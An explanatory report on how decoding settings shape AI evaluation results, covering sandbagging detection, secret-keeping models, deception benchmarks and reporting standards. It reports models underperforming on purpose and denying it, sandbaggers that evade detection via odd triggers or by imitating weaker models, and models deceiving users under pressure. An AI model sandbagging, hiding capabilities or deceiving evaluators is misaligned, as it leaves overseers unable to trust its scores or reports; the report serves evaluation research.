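Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B also produced no violations in 27,000 runs with reworded scenarios. That limits their average violation rate to about 0.01%, but the rate for any single wording, tested in 300 runs, could still be as high as 1%. Libert and colleagues add that the models may have learned to recognise this published scenario, in which case the limit is weak evidence about how they respond to other temptations to break rules.

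The rule requires independent samples, and repeated greedy runs are not independent. If greedy decoding returns the same text 300 times, the evaluator has one observation, which gives no bound on the rate at T = 1. Greedy runs can differ in practice. DeepSeek's 5.3% at T = 0 is 16 violations in 300 runs, whereas perfectly repeatable decoding would have given either 0 or 300. But these differences come from small numerical variations in the computation, not from sampling the model's distribution, so 300 greedy runs without a violation do not justify claiming that the rate is below 1%.

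## Whether a model is underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release them, and a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 model underperformed on a fictional test of this kind and then denied it.

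Most low scores have more ordinary causes. If a model answers Sydney when a test asks for Australia's capital, there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model never stored the fact | More training, or an outside source |
| Poor prompting | The instructions or the answer format confused the model | A clearer prompt |
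| Recall failure | The model stored the fact, but the question did not bring it out | Reasoning or added context |
| Sandbagging | The model would normally answer Canberra, but does worse because of the test | Removing the reason to underperform |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, even if the evaluator's prompt doesn't. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a test of translating French words. An instruction to act like a professional translator would be reasonable. A bad prompt can keep a model from exhibiting a capability it possesses, so finding a better prompt does not show that the model was underperforming on purpose.

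### How much is known about decoding

There is very little direct evidence on whether temperature or sample count changes a sandbagging verdict. No published study seems to have tested known sandbaggers at a range of temperatures and counted how often the verdict changed. Greenblatt and colleagues scored only greedy answers. Cacioli planned a rerun at T = 0.7 for *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) but reported only greedy results. A follow-up by Cacioli compares the two settings, but only for one small model told to underperform.

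Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, tested whether temperature alone can make a capable model look weak. They raised the temperature as high as 2.0 on a small Qwen model that got about 90% of multiple-choice reasoning questions right, and its accuracy fell by at most 13.4 points. On this test, a high temperature could explain a modest drop in accuracy but not a large one.

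### When more samples raise the score

Drawing more samples raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, even for a model that is guessing. The expected accuracy of a single answer stays the same. A higher pass@k from more samples therefore does not by itself show that the model was holding back.

The table shows expected scores for five imaginary models on questions with four options, where each letter is right equally often:

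| Model | One sample | At least one of ten right | Sandbagging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, picks at random | 25% | 94% | No |
| Knows every answer, picks at random | 25% | 94% | Yes |
| Knows nothing, always picks D | 25% | 25% | No |
| Knows every answer, always picks D | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Knows every answer, always picks the same wrong option | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Drawing more samples raises the scores of both models that answer at random by the same amount, although only one of them is underperforming on purpose. It doesn't raise the scores of the sandbaggers that repeat one answer. A higher temperature would make their answers vary, but it would also vary the answers of the ignorant model that always picks D.

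### Comparing a model with itself

To test for sandbagging, the evaluator has to vary only the model's incentive. The evaluator asks the same model the same questions, with the same decoding settings and sample count, once with a reason to underperform and once without. If the model does better without that reason, that is evidence of sandbagging.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such a comparison to check models they had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on some task, and the password could not contain any help with the questions. The gain also had to pass McNemar's test on 100 samples. The test ignores questions whose result stayed the same and compares how many improved with how many got worse. A 10-point gain on 100 questions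 passes if 15 improved and 5 got worse (p = 0.04), but not if 20 improved and 10 got worse (p = 0.10).

Sampling adds noise to this comparison because a question's result can change in either direction by chance. Suppose removing the incentive raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 60% on every question. With one sample per question at T = 1, about 30 of 100 questions would improve and 20 would get worse, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Greedy decoding removes most of this noise, but it can exaggerate a tiny change, as it does with rule-breaking rates near 50%. It can also miss a large change, such as a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 on a yes-or-no question. Drawing several samples per question and comparing success rates avoids both problems.

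Evaluators do not have a password for a real model, so they have to vary what it is told about its situation. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives models a system prompt warning that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would get them modified. It then asks questions with and without a note saying they are part of such an evaluation. This tests whether a model is willing to sandbag but does not show whether it did so on an earlier test.

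*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests 2,419 sandbagged answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B by replacing the reasoning behind each with reasoning from a control run. In nearly every case, the original reasoning contained signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the correct answer. The control run's reasoning may lead directly to that answer, so the test is better evidence of what caused the error than of what the model knew.

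A comparison can also miss sandbagging if the evaluator varies the wrong thing. One of the models in Taylor and colleagues' study underperformed on hacking tasks when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces, but not when it was indented by two. Changing what the prompt said about the stakes would probably not have revealed the sandbagging. Researchers have also trained models to sandbag by imitating a weaker model closely enough to pass for one.

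Comparing a model with what the evaluator expects of it is riskier still. Taylor and colleagues included a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing, which made it look larger. A team searching for sandbaggers put the chance that it was one at 95%, partly because they had expected it to do better. (The rules of the exercise encouraged confident answers.)

### Scoring below chance

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One of their methods is a forced-choice test, in which the patient must pick one of the given options for every question. If each question has two options, someone who knows nothing should get about half right. If a patient gets 15 or fewer of 50 right, which a guesser would do only 0.3% of the time, the patient probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. As Cacioli notes, few people who fake an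 impairment score this low, so a score near chance does not rule out faking.

This reasoning holds only if someone who doesn't know the answer has no reason to prefer a wrong one, but language models often do prefer one. Suppose an honest model faces 100 three-option questions and has the same probabilities on each as in the Australian example, with the right answer in second place at 0.30. Random guessing would get about 33 right. The model would get about 30 at T = 1, which is close to chance, but none with greedy decoding. An evaluator who saw only the greedy score might accuse the model of deliberately avoiding right answers when it had just ranked a wrong one first. Giving the model the same questions with no reason to underperform would reveal the mistake, because it would score just as low.

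In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli tried the test on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, using greedy decoding and giving only a letter. The prompt told them to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. All 12 combinations of model and subject scored above chance, which was 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

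The instruction to "deliberately underperform" had little effect on Qwen and Phi. When Cacioli instead told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, they scored below 10% in seven of eight cases, and Qwen scored only 2.4% in economics. They therefore had enough information to avoid right answers.

Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, but mainly by favouring certain letters. It chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 points.

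Larger models can behave differently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a set percentage of their ability. Both normally scored about 97%. They scored 98.0% and 91.6% when asked for 60%, but only 22.4% and 12.8% when asked for 40%. At lower targets both reached 1.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The forced-choice test would easily detect scores that low, at least when a model is following an instruction to do badly.

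### A preference for option E

Llama might have picked E and F so often because the options in those positions happened to be tempting. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this by rotating the options so that the same answers appeared under different letters. Both studies date from April 2026 and used one greedily decoded answer per question in their main tests.

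Across 2,000 questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% when the prompt told it to underperform. It chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the options were rotated. In the rotated order, its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Someone who tested it only on questions with the right answer at A would have found a below-chance score and might have concluded it was avoiding answers it knew.

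The bias toward E becomes visible only across many questions whose right answers are spread over all the letters. A single answer of E would not reveal it, because E is sometimes right. Sampling one question many times would not reveal it either, since the model might believe E is correct and keep choosing it.

The results for individual questions were less clear. Llama chose the same letter after rotation on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for tracking position. On another 19.7%, it chose the same content at its new letter. If it had picked letters at its overall rates regardless of the question, those figures would have been about 31% and 8%. So the content still had some influence, although Llama's answers strongly favored certain positions.

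Because this result was ambiguous, Cacioli repeated the test at T = 0.7 with five samples per question and used the most common answer. The share of questions on which Llama chose the same letter in both option orders fell to 18.1%, and the planned verdict changed from "ambiguous" to "mechanism unclear". The overall distribution of letters was still almost identical for the two orders, with E and F the most common. But it was probably less concentrated than under greedy decoding, because if Llama had still chosen E half the time in both orders, independently of the question, the letters would have matched on at least 25% of questions.

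This matters for detection because Cacioli proposes using the entropy of the letters as a warning sign. On a scale where 1 means a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 means it always uses the same one, Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 with greedy decoding. The follow-up required a value below 0.90. Changing the temperature can move a model across that threshold. For example, a model that gives E a probability of 0.5 on every question and divides the rest equally among the other nine letters has an entropy of 0.78 at T = 1 but 0.96 at T = 2.

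Training can create a similar bias. Gan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a weaker model's answers, then adjusted the strength of the change to reach chosen scores. When they pushed the score very low, the model chose D in 97% of its new errors. Two Llama models favoured A. The weaker model's errors were spread more evenly across the letters and concentrated more on hard questions. Gan and colleagues make no claim about intent.

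Much of the Qwen model's bias came from a nearly constant offset of 1.14 added to D's score. With greedy decoding, this offset changes the answer to D whenever the best option was ahead of D by less than 1.14. Subtracting the offset can reverse this, but changing the temperature cannot, because D keeps the highest score. On questions not used to estimate the offset, subtracting it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2% and cut the share of D answers from 70% to 13%. This correction requires access to the model's token scores.

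### Temperature, noise and withheld answers

A high temperature might make a model reveal something it is withholding. Cywiński and colleagues tested this with models trained to keep secrets, which is related to sandbagging but involves no test score. One model gave advice that fitted the user's gender but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed an encoded instruction but refused to reveal its content. A third gave hints about a word it was not allowed to say. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret.

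Raising the temperature helped the auditor only slightly, mostly by making the text less coherent. The gender model sometimes produced gendered words or emojis by accident. The model with the encoded instruction sometimes followed the instruction instead of answering the question about it, which revealed the instruction.

Writing the first words of the model's reply for it worked much better. With an opening such as "My secret is:", the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. Like reasoning text, the opening changes the probabilities the network computes. The wording mattered a lot, with success rates for ten openings ranging from 44.6% to 88.0% in preliminary tests on the gender model.

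In an older method, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights (*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, 2024). This would normally make a model worse, but it sometimes improved sandbagging models, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance more than the underlying ability. The method changes the network itself rather than a decoding setting. Unlike temperature, it can change the order of the token scores, so even greedy decoding may return a different answer.

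Taylor and colleagues later found the method unreliable. They divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. For models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. Like pass@k, the ratio uses the best of several results, so random variation tends to push it above 1 even when the noise does not help.

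## Settings that the evaluator cannot choose or does not see

Most of the tests in the earlier sections require the evaluator to choose the decoding settings. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public by running it on their own hardware. The leading closed models run on their developers' servers, and outsiders reach them through an interface that accepts some settings and rejects others. Recent models accept far fewer settings than earlier ones.

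### Controls that developers have withdrawn

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic's Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Claude Sonnet 5 does the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers its strongest models as of November 2026, also tells developers to leave out all three settings. For the previous version, *Claude Fable 5.1* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which resells the models, requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset.

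Anthropic explains very little about why it removed the setting. It recommends steering the models through prompting, and adds that T = 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". That is true but a weak reason for the removal, because T = 0 still made outputs much more repeatable. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, one developer complained that the change took effect the same day, with no transition period.

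OpenAI had already restricted temperature on its reasoning models. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an error message from GPT-5 nano stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. One participant guessed that OpenAI itself adjusts the sampling while the model reasons, but noted that the company had published no justification.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* currently tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none", and gives no reason. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack it, so they never accept these settings. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also lacks it, so the same rule would rule them out there too.

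Other developers still let evaluators choose more of the settings. *LifeSearch* (October 2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at temperature 0.

### Tests that outsiders can no longer run

Both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra always reason before answering, and Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the evaluator writes the start of the reply. Together with the limits on sampling, this rules out many of the tests described so far:

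| Test | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer, for knowledge, benchmarks or unlearning | T = 0 | Both models |
| SliCK's four categories of knowledge | T = 0, and T = 0.5 with top-k 40 | Both models |
| Insider trading at eleven temperatures | T from 0 to 1 | Both models |
| Encoding test from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | Reasoning switched off | Both models |
| Shkolnikov's comparison of true and false answers | Token probabilities | GPT-6 Astra |
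| Supplying the right first token, or an opening such as "My secret is:" | Writing the start of the reply | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Tests that draw many answers at T = 1 still work. An evaluator can estimate pass@k, check whether more than half the answers are right, or bound the rate of an event that never occurred in the sample. These results now describe the model with reasoning on.

A fixed top-p of 0.99 would also limit what an evaluator can conclude from a long run of failures. It can discard up to 1% of the probability at each step, so a right answer that begins with an unlikely token may never appear, however many answers the evaluator draws. The evaluator could still conclude that ordinary users are very unlikely to see the answer, but could not conclude that the network gives it no probability.

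### Settings that get lost on the way

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, doesn't always return an error when a setting has no effect. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter states that it will "silently ignore" temperature, top-p and top-k, and the request still succeeds. An evaluator could therefore set T = 0, see no error, and publish results labelled T = 0 that the model produced at its default temperature.

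An evaluator who leaves a decoding setting out of a request still has to find out what value the service used. OpenRouter's *Parameters* gives 1.0 as the default temperature.

Similarly, OpenRouter ignored one of its two reasoning effort settings on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026. Someone who used that setting to request low effort in May and ran the same code in July could have got different results from the same model, and might have attributed the difference to the model.

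### Two temperatures in one ranking

When only some models accept T = 0, evaluators who compare them often use T = 0 for those models and another temperature for the rest. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for two kinds of deception on software engineering tasks. In "active deception", the model recognises that a request is impossible, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects, but presents it as achievable. In "passive deception", the user openly asks for help misleading someone, for example by reporting that a failed deployment succeeded.

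The evaluators set T = 0 wherever the interface had a temperature setting and used the provider's defaults elsewhere, but they did not list which models ran at which setting. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude Opus 4.8 must have run at its default. GPT-5.5 probably did too. According to a forum thread titled *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request leaves reasoning effort at its default, but GPT-5.5 does not.

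With no added reward or pressure, the rates were:

| Model | Active deception | Passive deception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The two models with the least active deception probably ran at a different temperature from the rest. As with the rule-breaking rates, greedy decoding can turn a 40% chance of deception into 0%, so two identical models could get very different scores at different temperatures.

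A rough calculation shows which comparisons are at risk. Suppose each task comes down to a single choice between an honest and a deceptive reply, and greedy decoding gives the deceptive one on a share g of the tasks. On those tasks, deception has a probability between 0.5 and 1, and on the others it has a probability between 0 and 0.5. The rate at T = 1 must then satisfy:

$$\frac{g}{2} \leq \text{rate at } T = 1 \leq \frac{1+g}{2}$$

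If Qwen3.7-Max ran at T = 0, its passive deception rate at T = 1 could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. GPT-5.5's rate of 44% falls inside that range, so the results don't show which of the two deceives more at the same temperature. Qwen's active deception rate would be at least 18%, far above the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude, so the settings probably don't explain why those two have lower rates.

The order of those two means very little, though. Each rate comes from 120 replies, and GPT-5.5 gave three deceptive ones to Claude's four.

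Temperature differences between models can't explain a change in one model's results. For example, GPT-5.5's active deception rate rose from 2.5% to 55.0% when Liu and colleagues added pressure to the prompts, such as a threat of consequences for failure.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, runs five models in six languages at both T = 0 and default settings to check whether the scores are equivalent. It uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference falls within a chosen margin. This is better than finding no significant difference, which can happen because the sample is too small. The check can only include models that accept both settings, so it can't show whether a model that rejects T = 0 would have scored the same with it.

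### Why T = 0 can still give different answers

On a busy server, greedy decoding often returns different text for the same request. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the hardware divides up its sums, and therefore the last digits of the token scores. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can swap them and change the rest of the answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also names routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, as a source of variation.

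Greedy decoding (T = 0) makes these tiny differences matter more. If rounding changes one token's score by 0.001, its probability at T = 1 changes by at most about 0.025 percentage points. At T = 0, the same change can take a token from never appearing to always appearing. But this happens only when the top tokens' scores are nearly equal, whereas sampling can change the answer wherever the model is unsure. T = 0 therefore usually gives more repeatable results.

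Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much benchmark scores vary between runs with the same settings. They ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with T = 0, top-p 1 and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy in the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Their larger figure, a gap of up to about 70 points, does not compare two actual runs. The upper end counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, as pass@10 does, and the lower end counts it only if all ten did. These are the results for two tasks when the prompt included solved examples:

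| Model and task | Right in any run | Median run | Right in every run | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 88% | 69% | 44% | 50% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college maths | 75% | 31.5% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

GPT-4o often worded its logical deductions differently but almost always reached the same answer. In college maths, half of its answers changed at least once. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, which makes sense because they have more places where a near-tie between tokens can change the text.

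Atil and colleagues could not inspect the companies' servers, so they could only infer why the outputs varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time. This suggests that the variation came from the serving software rather than the network. The models are now old, and the spread on current ones could be different.

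### The judge model has settings too

Many of the verdicts described so far depend on a judge model. The judge's output is also decoded text, so its verdicts can change even when the answers stay the same. The model Larsen used to judge refusals ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical replies.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same oversight in aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Verdicts on borderline items then changed between identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement over 20 runs.

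An item with that much disagreement passes about half the time. If a safety test allows no failures and includes three such items, a system that passes everything else has about a one in eight chance of passing overall. Someone who sees only one run can't tell that the result was luck.

Setting T = 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when Tamba allowed only the most probable token at each step. Because the seven items were chosen for being borderline, they don't show how often verdicts flip across a whole benchmark. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept the setting, so evaluators who use these models as judges can't use it to reduce flips.

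Other tests of judges had similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering T from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still flipped on 7 of 29 questions. *LifeSearch* measured how often a judge gave the same verdict in all three runs. Setting T = 0 raised this rate from 94.5% to 98.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 91.3% to 94.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

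A more consistent judge is not necessarily a more accurate one. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two main judge models at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0, with ten runs per question. They measured agreement with reference labels and consistency, the share of consecutive runs with the same verdict. These results are for questions with human labels:

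| Judge and task | Agreement at T = 0.01 / 1 / 3 | Consistency at T = 0.01 / 1 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, choosing the better of two answers | 0.61 / 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, scoring answers singly after reasoning | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.82 / 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-27B, choosing the better of two answers | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B, scoring answers singly after reasoning | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.82 / 0.63 |

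Between T = 0.01 and T = 1, agreement with the human labels changed by at most 0.02 in any format, while consistency fell by up to 0.12. Agreement fell by up to 0.06 on a harder set of questions, but the reference labels for those came from GPT-5.4 instead of people. At T = 3, up to 49% of Qwen's verdicts did not follow the required format.

Li and colleagues suggest that a majority vote over several samples may be more robust than a single low-temperature verdict. The split in votes also shows which items the judge is unsure about, whereas identical verdicts at T = 0 would hide that uncertainty. But like voting on answers, voting on verdicts can't correct an error that the judge makes more often than not.

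Averages over many items are much steadier than individual scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1, but its average scores ranked the answers about equally well at both temperatures. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores to the chosen temperature of 0.7. Average severity hardly changed, and some judges were consistently too harsh or too lenient, so more repetition only "sharpens a biased estimate".

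In the physics study mentioned above, the judge's temperature affected its marking far less than the solution it was given. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured questions without a reference solution, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Giving it the correct solution lowered the error to about 0.11, and giving it a false one raised it to about 0.36.

### The case for fixed defaults

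Withdrawing the controls does help evaluation. Developers who build products on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can't change the temperature either, so a test at the default measures the model much as their users receive it. A fixed temperature also prevents mistakes like testing DeepSeek V3.1 only at T = 0, where it rarely broke the rules in the insider-trading scenario. It would also have kept the two evaluators in the Canberra example from disagreeing because of greedy decoding.

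The argument works only while the default stays the same and the evaluator knows what it is. Defaults already differ between models from the same company. Reasoning is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 and on by default in Claude Opus 5. The default effort level is higher on Fable 5.2 than on Opus 5.5, and Anthropic warns that the difference shows up "only as different cost, latency, and results". Even setting the level explicitly doesn't make models comparable, because the number of tokens each level allows changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

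Anthropic documented those changes, but an interface can also change without notice while the model's name stays the same. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests for GPT-5.2's token probabilities had stopped working a few days earlier. Another user reproduced the failure only when asking for two or more alternative tokens, so it may have been a bug rather than a decision by OpenAI. Either way, it could have disrupted an evaluation in progress.

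This is not evidence that any developer has secretly changed a model's temperature, but outsiders would struggle to tell if one did. They could ask the same question regularly and track how often each answer appears. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise Canberra's share from 45% to 57%, and 300 answers from before the change and 300 from after would usually be enough to detect the rise. But outsiders could not tell from the answers whether the developer had changed the temperature, the reasoning or the model itself.

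## What an evaluation report should state

Evaluators can report the decoding settings they chose and say which ones they could not see, even though they cannot always choose the settings themselves. Several checklists and official guides already ask for some of this information, but most published results leave it out.

### What existing guidance asks for

Sun, whose tests on TruthfulQA found almost no difference between greedy decoding and T = 0.3, ends with seven requirements for anyone who claims that a new method makes models more truthful:

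1. Report how much the training data overlaps with the test.
2. Use judge models from more than one family and report how far they agree.
3. Try at least two versions of the judge's instructions on the same answers.
4. Show that the method beats a sweep over temperature and top-p under the same conditions.
5. Report separate results for answers of similar length and for answers that are not refusals.
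6. Give confidence intervals, from at least 1,000 resamplings of the data.
7. Repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds.

The sweep matters because changing the temperature requires no training, so a method that does require training should do better. The repeats show how much scores vary by chance. In Sun's tests, changing the seed moved scores by about 1.3 points either way, more than the one-point gain from T = 0.3. The seven items leave out the token limit and the judge's temperature.

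Larsen found that refusals often flip between random seeds. The paper's conclusion recommends at least three answers per harmful request, but its abstract varies the number with the decoding settings: one answer with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when the evaluator pools several temperatures. The abstract's advice fits the data better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label among three answers matched the majority among five 97.4% of the time at T = 0.3, but 94.8% at T = 1.

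Both versions are designed to get the majority label right, which is the wrong target if one harmful reply is enough to cause damage. Suppose a model complies with a request 20% of the time. If we sample three answers, most of them will be refusals 90% of the time, so the test looks reliable. But all three will be refusals 51% of the time, and the test will then miss that the model sometimes complies.

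The most detailed official guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members are nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and the European Union. It advises evaluators to:

- document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k;
- report the reasoning effort;
- name the company that serves the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services;
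- document how many times they ran each question and how they combined the results, for example by pass@k, a majority vote or an average;
- keep full logs, including the judge model's.

The guidance leaves the token limit out of its list of settings. It also mainly covers tests of capability and explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not apply to most tests for lying, rule-breaking or refusal. Temperature can greatly affect the results of those tests, as it did in the insider-trading test.

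The US standards agency, NIST, released voluntary draft guidance in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their study of 14 models. They argue that a model is much easier for a developer to fix if it always fails the same tasks than if it fails different tasks each time.

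In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks for the model's version, temperature and prompts, the judge model's version and prompt, and confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. According to the network's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The summary does not list which settings to record, though an evaluator could hardly show that a sampled result is reproducible without recording them.

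### What evaluators disclose

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the groups and the token limit from 95.6%.

For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported a result. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

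These figures probably understate what evaluators have documented. The data came from leaderboards, evaluation software and other researchers' contributions, so a setting that appears only in a technical report could be missing. But someone comparing scores on a leaderboard doesn't see that setting either.

Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, and the prompts may have differed. Unless reports state the decoding settings, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from decoding.

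*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results in which evaluators can record this information. According to Reuel and colleagues, the format has fields for temperature, top-p, the token limit, the prompt and reasoning.

### Eight things to report

The list below combines published requirements with new ones. Together they cover the errors that decoding most often causes.

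| What to state | Error it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about usual, average or possible behaviour | Taking one success in many attempts for reliability | Partly published: the network asks how evaluators combine trials |
| Temperature, truncation, effort, token limit and sample count, with "provider default, not visible" where needed | Crediting the model with a difference that comes from the settings | Published, except for the "not visible" label, which is new |
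| The number of right answers to each question | Confusing a model that is always right on half the questions with one that is right half the time on all of them | Partly published: the NIST draft suggests results by question |
| Greedy and sampled results, where the model allows both | Taking a narrow lead for one answer as certainty | New |
| A control that guesses or never saw the facts | Counting lucky guesses as knowledge | New as a general rule |
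| A sweep over settings when the verdict is near a threshold | Reporting a verdict that holds at only one temperature | New for verdicts; Sun requires sweeps for new methods |
| The judge's version, prompt and settings | Blaming the model for a change in the judge | Published: ISED asks for the version and prompt, and Tamba shows why the temperature matters |
| The model's version and the dates of the test | Blaming the model for a change in the service | Version published, dates new |

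An evaluation report should state whether its claim is about usual, average or possible behaviour, because the right settings depend on this. A claim about average behaviour needs the settings that people will use. For a claim about possible behaviour, the network accepts that evaluators may adapt the prompt and settings to each model, since a poorly suited prompt shows little about what the model could do. The grading should stay the same for every model.

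The report should also state whether its claim covers only the questions in the test or all questions of that kind, because the two need different error bars. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the first "benchmark accuracy" and on the second "generalized accuracy".

A report should list the decoding settings, including the token limit, which can determine the result, as it did in one of Yang's comparisons of base and trained models. If the evaluator can't see a setting, the report should say "provider default, not visible", because a blank could also mean that the evaluator forgot to report it. Some developers no longer let users control these settings, so this label will often be the only accurate entry.

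Larsen's table of settings is a good example to follow. It lists the software versions, hardware, batch size, all four temperatures, the five seeds and the 512-token limit. It also records that top-p and top-k were off and that one judge ran at its default temperature.

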